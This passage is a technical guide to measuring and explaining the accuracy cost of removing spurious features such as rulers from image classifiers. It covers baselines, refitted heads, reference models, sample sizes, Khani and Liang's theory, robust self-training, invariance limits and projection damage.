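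One random draw is not enough, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between random choices of directions that a single baseline could support a false conclusion by luck. With 20 draws, a correction that does no more harm than a random edit would look worse than all 20 only about 5% of the time (1 in 21).

If matched random removals reduce accuracy as much as the correction does, the loss comes from general disturbance, and correcting at a different layer may help. If the correction lowers accuracy clearly more, the head was using something along the artifact direction, which could be the ruler or a core feature. The developer should repeat the comparison within each group to find out which. For a frozen head, the ruler-free images are the most informative, since P-ClArC should barely change them.

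### Refitting the head

A model can also lose accuracy because its old head no longer suits the edited activations, even though they still contain the information the task needs. To check this, the developer freezes the edited network and trains a new head on its activations, using equal numbers of images from each group so that the ruler doesn't help predict the label. The developer also needs to train a new head on the *unedited* activations of the same images, because any improvement might otherwise come from the balanced data rather than from fitting the head to the edited activations.

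Suppose the average group accuracy is 80% with the old head on edited activations, 88% with a new head on edited activations and 89% with a new head on unedited ones. The old head's poor fit then accounts for eight points of the loss, and the information destroyed by the projection accounts for about one. If the new head had also reached only 80% on edited activations, the destroyed information would account for all nine points, at least for a head of that type. We prove in a later section what a refitted linear head can recover.

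The new head needs enough images that the network has not trained on. When Delzer and Bender refitted a head on 32 training images, the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost nothing left to learn. A failure to recover then is not evidence that information is missing.

A variant of this test measures the shortcut's contribution directly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* removes a property and then supplies its correct value as an explicit input. If the removal took out nothing else, performance should recover. For the skin classifier, this would mean fitting a head on the edited activations plus a yes/no entry for the ruler, using data with the original skew. If this raised the overall score in the 1,000-image example from 89.0% to 91.2%, against the original 91.4%, then 2.2 of the 2.4 lost points came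 from removing the ruler, and the remaining 0.2 may be collateral damage. The estimate is rough because a yes/no entry does not restore everything the network encoded about the ruler, such as its length.

### A reference model trained on balanced data

None of these tests measures the accuracy that the core features can support. The best estimate comes from training a second model with the same architecture on data in which the ruler is equally common in both classes. In that data, the ruler doesn't help predict the class, so training doesn't favor the shortcut.

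Suppose that in the 1,000-image example this reference model correctly classifies 91% of the images where the ruler agrees with the class and 88% of those where it conflicts.

| Part of the test set | Original | Corrected | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler agrees with the class | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Ruler conflicts with the class | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| All images | 91.4% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

Of the six points lost where the ruler agrees with the class, five were shortcut-inflated accuracy and one may be damage. The larger shortfall, eight points where the ruler conflicts with the class, could come from damage or from a shortcut that the correction only partly removed. The paired images can help distinguish the two. A corrected model that matched the reference in every group would show no sign of damage.

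In the pacemaker experiment by Weng and colleagues, the network trained on moderately skewed X-rays scored higher than the one trained on balanced X-rays only when the test images had the same skew. On balanced images it did no better, so its entire advantage depended on the skew.

If developers balance a training set by discarding images, the rarest group limits the size of all the others. If few images remain, a reference model trained on them will be weak for that reason alone, and a corrected model that matches it may still have lost considerable accuracy. Retraining the original model on a random subset of the same size gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using less data. Accuracy also varies between training runs, so a gap of a point or two between single runs means little.

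### Corrections that only shrink the response

A corrected model may respond less to the ruler because it responds less to everything. Suppose adding a ruler used to raise the melanoma score by 4 and an irregular border raised it by 5. After the correction, the figures are 2 and 2.5. The ruler's effect has halved, but it is still 80% as large as the border's. If all the scores have moved halfway towards the decision threshold, no predictions have changed.

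Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the model's scores on ordinary images guards against mistaking a small spread of scores for insensitivity to the edits. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, one classifier trained on shuffled labels looked almost insensitive because its largest response was only 0.023 times the typical figure for melanoma classifiers. But its scores hardly varied, and dividing by their standard deviation raised the ratio to 0.47.

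*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in models that update their diagnosis after a radiologist corrects their description of a breast lesion. The researchers counted the harm from corrections that made the diagnosis worse separately from the gain from those that made it better. A training method meant to reduce harm did so in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the gain by more each time. In an experiment on bird photographs, a penalty on harm left 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the gain. When the researchers rescaled the responses of the models with and without the penalty to cause equal harm, the two performed almost identically on average.

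The same control is easy to apply to projection, although this evidence is not about projection. The developer multiplies the original model's scores, measured from the decision threshold, by a constant that makes its response to the ruler equal to the corrected model's. The rescaled model has exactly the original accuracy in every group. If the corrected model is no more accurate than the rescaled one on images where the ruler conflicts with the class, the correction has only shrunk the scores.

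Lai and colleagues also found that harm can look lower because a model starts from worse predictions. Similarly, an accuracy gap between groups can shrink because the higher accuracy falls. If the two groups' accuracies go from 96% and 50% to 60% and 50%, the gap shrinks from 46 points to 10 but neither group does better, so any report of the gap should include both accuracies.

### How many conflicting images are enough

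Conflicting images matter most in these tests but are usually the scarcest. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images is commonly estimated as 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses this estimate to decide when a fall in estimated worst-group accuracy is large enough to stop training. For the 100 conflicting images in the example, at 80% accuracy, the margin is about 8 points. The rise from 50% to 80% is well outside that margin, but the eight-point shortfall against the reference model could be sampling error. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 conflicting images.

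Medical test sets are often small. The classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested caught 87.0% of 23 melanomas, with a 95% interval of 67.9% to 95.5%. In most of Delzer and Bender's data sets, the 200-image validation set had only two images in each conflicting group. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that gets both right could still have a true accuracy as low as 16%.

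Trying many settings makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. A model that guesses gets two conflicting images right a quarter of the time. If a developer tries the projection at 13 layers and each resulting model guesses independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is about 98%. The true figure is lower because real models at neighbouring layers make similar errors, but the risk remains. On one set of celebrity photographs, Delzer and Bender chose layer 1 based on validation accuracy, but layer 6 was best on the test images. Developers who can't collect more conflicting images can make some by adding or erasing the artifact, though edited images carry their own risks.

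The original and corrected models should be tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, among the 900 images where the ruler agrees with the class, the prediction changes from right to wrong on 60 and from wrong to right on 6. The loss is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The margin would be 2.3 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of images. Lai and colleagues resampled their cases many times and recomputed the difference between models each time. Their intervals still left out the variation between training runs, which takes several runs to measure.

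A statistically insignificant difference does not show that a correction is harmless, since a small test set will miss most damage. To show that it is harmless, the developer has to choose the largest acceptable loss before running the test, and the whole confidence interval for the loss has to fall within that limit. Lai and colleagues applied a similar rule. If the limit is one point of clean accuracy and the measured loss is 0.5 points with a margin of error of 1.7, the true loss could be as high as 2.2 points, so the test is inconclusive.

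## Why a model retrained without the feature can lose accuracy

Khani and Liang proved that a model retrained without the spurious feature can be less accurate than the model it replaces, because training without the feature fills gaps in the data differently. This can happen even though the new model cannot use the shortcut and no projection disturbs its activations. Their simplest example shows how.

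### Reading colour off the ruler

Suppose a clinic wants to predict a severity score for skin lesions, and the score equals twice the border irregularity plus twice the colour variation. Dermatologists choose a ruler whose length equals the border irregularity plus α times the colour variation. The clinic is invented, but the numbers come from Khani and Liang's simplest example. The ruler adds no information about severity, because border and colour already determine its length.

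The training set contains one photograph, which has a border irregularity of 1, no colour variation, a ruler length of 1 and a severity of 2. A linear model predicts severity as a weighted sum of the features, and infinitely many choices of weights fit this photograph perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares. In linear regression, gradient descent does exactly this if the weights start at zero, and some researchers suspect that it does something similar in deep networks.

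Without the ruler, the smallest fit puts a weight of 2 on the border and 0 on colour, and the squared weights add up to 4. Khani and Liang call this the core model. The full model, which also receives the ruler length, can put a weight of 1 on the border and 1 on the ruler. This also predicts 2, but the squared weights add up to 2. So training produces a model that uses the ruler, even though the border alone fits the data.

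The two models give different predictions for a lesion with varied colour. The core model ignores colour because nothing in training required it to use colour. The full model didn't learn to use colour either, but the ruler grows by α for each unit of colour variation, so its prediction also grows by α. The correct increase is 2. If α is 2, the full model is exactly right, and deleting the ruler makes the model worse. Deletion raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because the full model's increase of α is then closer to 2 than the core model's increase of 0. If α is −2, because dermatologists use shorter rulers for colourful lesions, the full model is off by 4 for each unit of colour variation and the core model by only 2, so deletion helps.

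### How much weight the spurious feature receives

In the general case, *z* is a list of *d* core features, and there are *n* training examples. The target is y = θᵀz and the spurious feature is s = βᵀz, both without noise, where θ and β are lists of true weights. Because *n* is smaller than *d*, the training inputs span only some of the directions in which inputs can vary. The matrix Π keeps the part of a vector that lies in these seen directions, and I − Π keeps the part in the unseen ones.

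The core model's smallest fit is Πθ. It has the correct weights in the seen directions and zero in all others.

For the full model, let *w* be the weight on *s*. The core features then have to account for the rest of the target, y − ws, which equals (θ − wβ)ᵀz. The smallest weights that fit this on the training data are Π(θ − wβ). Training therefore chooses the *w* that minimizes

‖Πθ − wΠβ‖² + w² = θᵀΠθ − 2w θᵀΠβ + w² βᵀΠβ + w²

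Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

The numerator measures how much the target and the spurious feature agree in the seen directions. If they are unrelated in those directions, the spurious feature gets no weight. The 1 in the denominator comes from the penalty on *w* itself.

Since s = βᵀz, the full model is equivalent to a model of the core features alone with weights Πθ + w(I − Π)β. The full and core models both have the correct weights in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, the core model's weights are zero, while the full model's are w times those in β.

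### The condition for a loss

All errors come from the unseen directions. For a test input, let *u* be the part of the target that comes from them, and let *v* be the corresponding part of the spurious feature. The core model misses *u* completely, so its mean squared error is the average of u². The full model guesses *wv* in place of *u*, and its mean squared error is the average of (u − wv)². Subtracting the first from the second gives

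error of full model − error of core model = w² E[v²] − 2w E[uv]

where E denotes the average over the test population. Removal raises the error when this difference is negative, which requires *w* to lie between 0 and 2E[uv]/E[v²]. This is Khani and Liang's main result, Proposition 1, in a slightly different notation.

The midpoint of that interval, E[uv]/E[v²], is the ideal weight for the population, the multiple of *v* that best predicts *u*. Training can't compute this weight, so it uses the relationship between the target and the spurious feature in the seen directions. If that relationship is similar in the unseen directions, *w* is close to ideal and removing the feature lowers accuracy. If it has the opposite sign there, or is much weaker, removal raises accuracy.

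The average depends on which inputs the population contains, so removing the same feature can reduce accuracy in one population and improve it in another. Khani and Liang show this with three core features, θ = [2, 2, 2], β = [1, 2, −2] and one training example, z = [1, 0, 0], whose target is 2 and spurious feature is 1. The example covers only z₁, so θᵀΠβ = 2 and βᵀΠβ = 1, and the formula gives w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The full model therefore has a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on *s*, which is equivalent to weights of [2, 2, −2] on the core features.

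| | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ | Squared error per unit of variance in z₂ | Squared error per unit of variance in z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Full model (implied) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 16 |
| Core model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For a population that varies only in z₂, removing the spurious feature raises the error from 0 to 4 per unit of variance. For one that varies only in z₃, it lowers the error from 16 to 4. When both vary, write Σ₂₂ and Σ₃₃ for their variances and Σ₂₃ for their covariance (with all features centred on zero). The full model's error is 16Σ₃₃ and the core model's is 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃, so removal helps when

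Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃

The 2020 preprint describes this example the wrong way round. According to its text and the Stanford AI Lab's blog post, removal helps populations that vary in z₂, and the preprint prints the condition for removal to help as 2Σ₂₃ + 3Σ₂₂ ≤ Σ₃₃. With equal variances and no covariance, that condition implies that removal does not help, but removal halves the error from 16 to 8. The directions given here follow from the preprint's general formula for the difference in error.

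### Balanced data and disjoint features

Khani and Liang prove that two simple precautions are not enough to rule out a loss of accuracy or to guarantee that a model ignores the spurious feature. One is to check that the features that determine whether a ruler is present are unrelated to those that determine the diagnosis. The other is to balance the data so that rulers are equally common in both classes.

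Even when the target and the spurious feature depend on different core features, those core features can be correlated in a small training set. Take θ = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β = [0, 1, 0, 1], so that z₁ and z₃ determine the target while z₂ and z₄ determine the spurious feature. The only training example is [1, 1, 0, 0], where z₁ and z₂ are both high, and the formula gives the spurious feature a weight of 1/3. On the test input [0, 0, 1, 1], where z₃ and z₄ are also both high, the target is 1, the core model predicts 0 and the full model predicts 1/3, so removing the spurious feature raises the squared error from 0.44 to 1. On the input [0, 0, 1, −1], the full model predicts −1/3, and removal lowers the error from 1.78 to 1. Khani and Liang's first corollary generalizes this example. If there are at least four core features and fewer than d − 1 training examples, then for any non-zero θ and β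 that are not multiples of each other, there is a training set for which removal lowers the error on one test set and raises it on another.

Removal is guaranteed not to raise the error if the features are disjoint and, in addition, the test features are uncorrelated with equal variance. In the example above, removal lowers the total error from 2.0 to 1.5. If β is a multiple of θ, however, the spurious feature is a rescaled copy of the target, and removing it never lowers the error.

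The corollary on balanced data is more surprising. Khani and Liang take θ = [1, 0, 1, 0], β = [1, 1, −1, −1] and two training examples, [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0]. The targets are 1 and 0, but both examples have s = 1, so the spurious feature can't help to tell them apart. It still gets a weight of 1/3, because it lets the model fit both examples with smaller weights overall.

| Test inputs (each pair has s = 1, 1 and y = 1, 0) | Full model's mean squared error | Core model's mean squared error |
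|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| [0, 0, 1, −2] and [0, 1, 0, 0] | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Khani and Liang give the pair in the top row, and the other pair is easy to construct. In both, *s* and *y* have the same values as in training, so a developer can't tell from the artifact labels and class labels alone whether removal will help. That depends on the core features, and developers usually find out only by measuring on test images.

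Training a reference model on balanced data removes the statistical reason for using the ruler, but a model with more features than examples may still give it some weight. A developer should therefore run the paired-image test on the reference model too.

### Removing one spurious feature of several

Images often contain more than one artifact, and developers may notice only one of them. When there are several spurious features, each with its own list of true weights βⁱ, the smallest fit gives feature *i* the weight

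wᵢ = (θᵀΠβⁱ − Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ βⁱᵀΠβʲ) / (1 + βⁱᵀΠβⁱ)

The sum in the numerator is the contribution of the other spurious features. If they resemble feature *i* in the seen directions and have positive weights, deleting one of them shrinks the sum and increases wᵢ.

In Khani and Liang's example, θ = [2, 2, 2], the spurious features have β¹ = [1, −3, 0] and β² = [1, 0, −3], and the training example is again [1, 0, 0]. With both spurious features present, each gets a weight of 2/3, and the implied weights are [2, −2, −2]. Removing the second spurious feature raises the first one's weight to 1 and changes the implied weights to [2, −3, 0]. The error per unit of variance falls from 16 to 4 for z₃ but rises from 16 to 25 for z₂. Similarly, deleting rulers from a skin classifier could increase its reliance on ink.

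The blog post states this as a general rule, but it has exceptions under the formula. Removing one spurious feature has no direct effect on another's weight if the two are unrelated in the seen directions, and it can reduce that weight if they are negatively related.

Khani and Liang found a modest version of the effect in the celebrity photographs described earlier, where a network predicts whether a person wears lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. They compared a network that also received hair colour with one that did not. Without hair colour, accuracy for people who wear earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy with the earrings entry at its less favourable setting fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

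### Robust self-training

The full model's advantage in the severity example is that it has absorbed something true about colour. It can pass that knowledge on to a model that has no access to the ruler, provided the developer has unlabelled data. Khani and Liang use a method called robust self-training, which Liang and other researchers had developed to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs. The developer

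1. trains the full model on the labelled examples,
2. uses it to predict a label for each unlabelled example, spurious feature included, and
3. trains a new model, without the spurious feature, on the true labels and the predicted ones together.

In the three-feature example, an unlabelled input [0, 1, 0] has *s* = 2, so the full model labels it 2. The input [0, 0, 1] has *s* = −2 and gets the label −2. A model trained on these labels and the original example learns the weights [2, 2, −2] and puts no weight on *s*. Khani and Liang prove more generally that, given more than *d* independent unlabelled examples, the new model's weights are Πθ + w(I − Π)β, and it makes the same predictions as the full model on every input.

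Robust self-training makes the new model's predictions independent of the artifact itself, so they don't shift when a new clinic uses different rulers, as the full model's do. But the new model also copies the full model's mistakes, such as the weight of −2 on z₃ where the true weight is 2. The method therefore suits cases where the full model is more accurate for the population that matters but the artifact may change. In theory, it doesn't help a population for which the full model is already inaccurate.

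### The experiments

Khani and Liang ran experiments on three data sets where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. They used small labelled samples so that many directions would stay unseen, and averaged the results over 50 training runs.

The experiment on celebrity photographs used 1,000 labelled examples, 50,000 unlabelled examples and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The earrings feature was a yes/no entry attached to the pixels, and removing it meant dropping that entry.

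| Group | Share of test set | Full model | Core model | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All photographs | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy within groups changed by up to 26 points. The overall loss has two causes. One is that the full model used the link between earrings and lipstick as a shortcut, which raised its test accuracy because the test photographs have the same link as the training photographs. The group results suggest that losing this shortcut explains most of the loss, since accuracy fell in both groups where earrings and lipstick agree and rose in the other two.

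The figures can also be grouped by whether earrings and lipstick agree (both or neither), which they do in 67.8% of the photographs. The core model is right on 82.5% of these and 82.4% of the rest, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the agreement. The full model is right on 87.6% of the photographs where they agree and 74.7% of the rest. At these rates, the core model would be more accurate in any collection where earrings and lipstick agree in fewer than about 60% of photographs. Khani and Liang also report that the full model's accuracy is 66.7%, almost 16 points below the core model's, when each photograph has whichever earrings entry is worse for the full model.

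However, the earrings remain visible in the photographs, so the core model could in principle still detect them from the pixels without the explicit entry.

The second data set, Double-MNIST, consists of pairs of handwritten digits. The task is to name the left digit, and the spurious feature is the label of the right one, which matches the left in 90% of pairs. Removing this feature lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs. The equally weighted average of the two groups again rose, from 75.0% to 79.5%.

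On Double-MNIST, robust self-training behaved roughly as the theory predicts, restoring overall accuracy to 92.7% while accuracy on non-matching pairs dropped back to 56.7%. On the celebrity photographs, it did better than the theory predicts. It recovered 0.7 of the lost percentage point, and the rare groups kept nearly all of their gains. Khani and Liang report this difference but don't explain it.

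The last data set contains Wikipedia comments, which a simple linear classifier labels as toxic or not. The spurious features are 17 identity terms such as "gay", "Chinese" and "young". Replacing them with a placeholder lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also shrank the largest gap in accuracy between toxic comments with different identity terms from 70.1 points to 28.4, and the gap for non-toxic comments from 20.5 to 1.8. Robust self-training helped less here, reaching 89.6%. Khani and Liang attribute part of the loss to the labels. For example, annotators had marked the phrase "username is gay" as toxic. A model that ignores the word "gay" will be marked wrong on such comments, however much unlabelled data it is trained on.

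More labelled data should shrink the accuracy loss, because each new example can cover a direction the training data had missed. Khani and Liang confirmed this on Double-MNIST, where the gap between the two models narrowed as the training set grew. In the theory, the gap closes completely once the examples span all *d* directions. Even then, the full model still gives the spurious feature a weight of w = θᵀβ/(1 + βᵀβ), which is zero only if θ and β are at right angles. In the three-feature example, w is 0.2. Such a model is perfectly accurate until the relationship between the spurious feature and the other features changes.

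### Losses with plenty of data

Khani and Liang's theorem assumes noiseless data and fewer examples than features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a case closer to ordinary practice, with noisy labels and a training penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. Each input has a core half, such as a boat, and a spurious half, such as the blue background behind it. The two halves are correlated, but only the core half affects the label.

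Bombari and Mondelli measure a model's reliance on the spurious half of an input by replacing the core half with one from an unrelated input and computing the covariance, *C*, between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious half has *C* = 0. Without a regularization penalty, *C* is zero on average when there are more examples than features. A penalty usually improves accuracy on noisy data, but it also shifts some weight from the core half to the spurious half. They prove that, given enough examples and core features that are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty that minimizes test loss lies in a range where *C* is positive and increases with the penalty. The model tuned for the lowest test loss therefore uses the spurious feature.

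The background feature helps only as long as boats appear on blue backgrounds. If the output and the label both have mean zero and variance one, and the halves of the test inputs are independent, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.6 that is 0.4, or 40% of the label's variance. Bombari and Mondelli show that training a wide network with random hidden weights behaves like penalized linear regression even when the developer sets the penalty to zero, which may help to explain why large networks pick up shortcuts so readily. They vary the penalty but don't delete the feature, so they do not measure the loss from removal. Their result implies that a developer who tunes a model on data with the original correlation will tend to select one that would lose accuracy without the feature.

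All of this assumes that the developer knows which feature is spurious. When nobody has labelled it, one can compare several sources of data, such as hospitals, and look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct worst cases in which exhaustive search could identify the stable features from the data, but no fast algorithm can, provided that another problem is as intractable as they assume. They also find that the variety of the sources matters more than their number. In one of their models, the number of examples needed from each source is inversely proportional to the number of sources and to the square of how much the spurious relationship differs between them. Doubling the number of hospitals therefore halves the requirement, while doubling that difference cuts it to a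 quarter.

### Erasing every trace of the feature

Some developers go further than deleting a column and train the network until no one can tell from its activations whether the feature was present. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried this with rulers in skin lesion photos. This kind of training can also suppress core features that correlate with the ruler.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a lower limit on the cost. They were concerned with fairness between populations, such as men and women, but the argument also works for photographs with and without rulers. If the activations have the same distribution in both populations, any head that reads them must predict "melanoma" at the same rate in both, a condition known as demographic parity. Let the true melanoma rates be p₁ and p₂ and the common predicted rate *r*. The error rate in a population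 is at least the gap between its true rate and its predicted rate, because each wrong prediction can shift the predicted rate by at most one case. So

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

At least one of the two groups must have an error rate of half the difference in their melanoma rates or more. Suppose 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are melanomas, against 10% of the others. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 50 points, even if lesion shape distinguishes melanomas from other lesions perfectly. How much the clinic notices depends on which group the errors fall in. If a fifth of the photographs have rulers and all the errors fall on them, the overall error rate can be as low as 10%, even though half of the photographs with rulers are misclassified.

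When the predicted rates are only roughly equal, the limit falls by the remaining difference between them. Partial erasure can therefore reduce accuracy much less than complete erasure.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records, predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 while hiding the person's gender. The true rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the lower limit on the sum of the error rates for men and women is 19.7 points. The ordinary network's sum was 27.5 points, so the limit alone did not force a loss of accuracy. At a moderate setting, hiding gender cut the difference in predicted rates from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the overall error from 15.7% to 16.6%. At a setting ten times stronger, the difference shrank only to 2.8 points, while the overall error rose to 20.1%.

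Accuracy falls less when activations must have the same distribution in both populations within each class, rather than overall. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. For the skin classifier, the within-class version requires melanomas photographed with a ruler to have the same distribution of activations as melanomas photographed without one, and likewise for benign lesions. The classifier can still predict melanoma more often among photographs with rulers if melanomas are more common there, so Zhao and Gordon's limit does not apply.

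Parikh and colleagues compared the two on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. They first discarded half of the positive cases from the population that had fewer, to widen the difference in rates between the populations.

| Data set | AUC of ordinary model | Same distribution overall | Same distribution within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
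| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Forcing the overall distributions to match lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data, while matching them only within each class lowered it by at most 0.03. On the X-rays, both methods had little effect on AUC but removed the feature only partially. A separate classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies reported harmless removal because their methods removed less than intended. This may also explain why Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei lost no AUC on plain images in their ruler experiments.

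The within-class version discards information about severity if melanomas with rulers are on average more advanced than those without, because it forces the two to look alike. It also makes it harder to produce probabilities that are accurate in both populations. Unlike the overall version, though, it still works when the disease becomes more or less common. When Parikh and colleagues trained on data with equal rates and tested on data with very unequal ones, the difference in predicted rates under the overall version grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the difference in error rates under the within-class version stayed at 0.05 or below.

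### Deleting the feature from a frozen model

Khani and Liang's theorem compares two models, each trained from scratch on its own set of features. A projection instead removes the spurious feature from a trained model whose other weights were fitted with that feature present.

In the three-feature example, the full model has weights of 1 on both z₁ and *s*. If a developer freezes the model and holds *s* at its average of zero, the remaining weights are [1, 0, 0], and the model predicts 1 for the training example, whose target is 2. Retraining without *s* would have raised the weight on z₁ to 2.

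| | Weights on z₁, z₂, z₃ | Error per unit of variance in z₁ | In z₂ | In z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (implied) | [2, 2, −2] | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Retrained core model | [2, 0, 0] | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Frozen model with *s* held at zero | [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The frozen model is wrong even in the direction that the training data covered, and the theorem does not apply to this part of the loss. This error occurs because the full model had relied partly on z₁ and partly on the spurious feature. Refitting the head would fix it here, because z₁ is intact.

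A refitted head is closer to the theorem's setting because it is a newly trained linear model without the feature. In one experiment, Delzer and Bender refitted a head on 32 images, which span at most 32 directions of a layer with, say, 512 activations. The penalty on large weights determines the head's weights in the remaining directions, and the result can differ between groups in the way that Khani and Liang describe. The exact formulas apply only if the head minimizes squared error and the target is an exact linear function of the edited activations, which is rarely true of a classifier.

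## Predicting damage from the overlap between artifact and class directions

Retraining a model without a feature can change every weight, which makes the resulting accuracy losses hard to predict. Projecting the feature out leaves the weights unchanged, and if the head is linear, a short formula gives the exact change in every score. A developer can therefore calculate the unintended damage before using the edit.

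### How projection changes a linear head's score

A linear head multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, so its score is w·a + b. P-ClArC replaces *a* with a − v vᵀ(a − z), and putting this into the score changes it by

−(w·v)(v·(a − z))

The factor w·v is how much the head's score rises when the activations move one unit along the artifact direction *v*. The factor v·(a − z) is how far this input lies from the average artifact-free input along *v*. A photograph with a ruler lies far along *v*, and the change to its score is the intended correction. For a photograph without a ruler, any change is unintended. Damage therefore requires both a head that responds to *v* and artifact-free inputs that differ along it.

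Because *z* is the average artifact-free input, the changes to artifact-free scores average out to zero. Some scores rise and others fall, typically by |w·v| times the standard deviation of these inputs along *v*. The changes do most harm when melanomas fall and moles rise. Let δ be the average activations of artifact-free melanomas minus those of artifact-free moles. The gap between the two average scores is w·δ before the edit and

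w·δ − (w·v)(v·δ)

afterwards.

In the two-activation network from the first section, the head adds the border and ruler activations, so w = (1, 1). If the average ruler-free mole is at (0, 0) and the average ruler-free melanoma is at (2, 0), their scores differ by 2.

| Direction removed | Angle from the ruler axis | w·v | v·δ | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0° | 1 | 0 | 2 |
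| (0.28, 0.96) | 16° | 1.24 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 37° | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 53° | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.24 |

Tilting the removed direction 16 degrees toward the class direction closes a third of the score gap between the average melanoma and the average mole, and tilting it 37 degrees closes five sixths. At 45 degrees, the removed direction is the head's weight vector, so every input gets the same score. Beyond 45 degrees, the average mole scores higher than the average melanoma.

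The sign of the overlap also affects the gap. If the removed direction points partly away from melanoma, as (−0.28, 0.96) does, then v·δ is −0.56 and the gap widens to 2.38.

How many predictions change depends on the head's threshold and on *z*. Suppose the head predicts melanoma when the score exceeds 1, and the edit removes (0.6, 0.8). If half of the artifact-free images show melanomas, *z* is (1, 0). The average mole then scores 0.84 and the average melanoma 1.16, so both predictions stay correct. If nearly all the artifact-free images show moles, *z* is close to (0, 0). The average mole then scores about 0 and the average melanoma about 0.32, so the model misclassifies the melanoma. Lowering the threshold would fix this in a network with two activations. In a real layer, hundreds of other activations also contribute to the score, and their variation can easily make classes only 0.32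 apart hard to separate.

### Where the overlap comes from

Correlation in the data is one source of overlap. If a developer estimates *v* as the average activations with a ruler minus the average without one, and melanomas are more common among the ruler photographs, the difference includes part of δ. Suppose 60% of lesions with a ruler are melanomas, compared with 10% of those without one. The estimate then equals the ruler's true effect plus half of δ, which is (1, 0) in the example.

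| Ruler's true effect on the activations | Estimated direction before scaling | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (1, 4) | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The contamination is the same in each row, but it tilts the direction more when the artifact has a weak effect on the activations, so these artifacts are the riskiest to remove with a direction estimated this way. Estimating within a single class, as Delzer and Bender recommend, removes the δ/2 contamination, but it doesn't help if the melanomas that doctors measure are also the more advanced ones.

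Erogullari and colleagues found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped in celebrity photographs, while attributes that rarely occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", pointed in opposite directions. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Erogullari and colleagues score each of their 40 attributes as one minus its average absolute cosine with the others, so 1 means no overlap. This average can hide a serious overlap, since an attribute with a cosine of 0.9 to one other attribute and 0 to the remaining 38 would score 0.98.

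The network may also encode two features along overlapping directions, in which case even a perfect estimate of the artifact direction overlaps with core features. When a layer represents more features than it has activations, some of their directions must overlap. As *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains, an active feature then partly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) treats a layer as a sum of such directions. In its small simulation of changing one feature at a time, the model's outputs were closer to the correct ones when the directions overlapped less.

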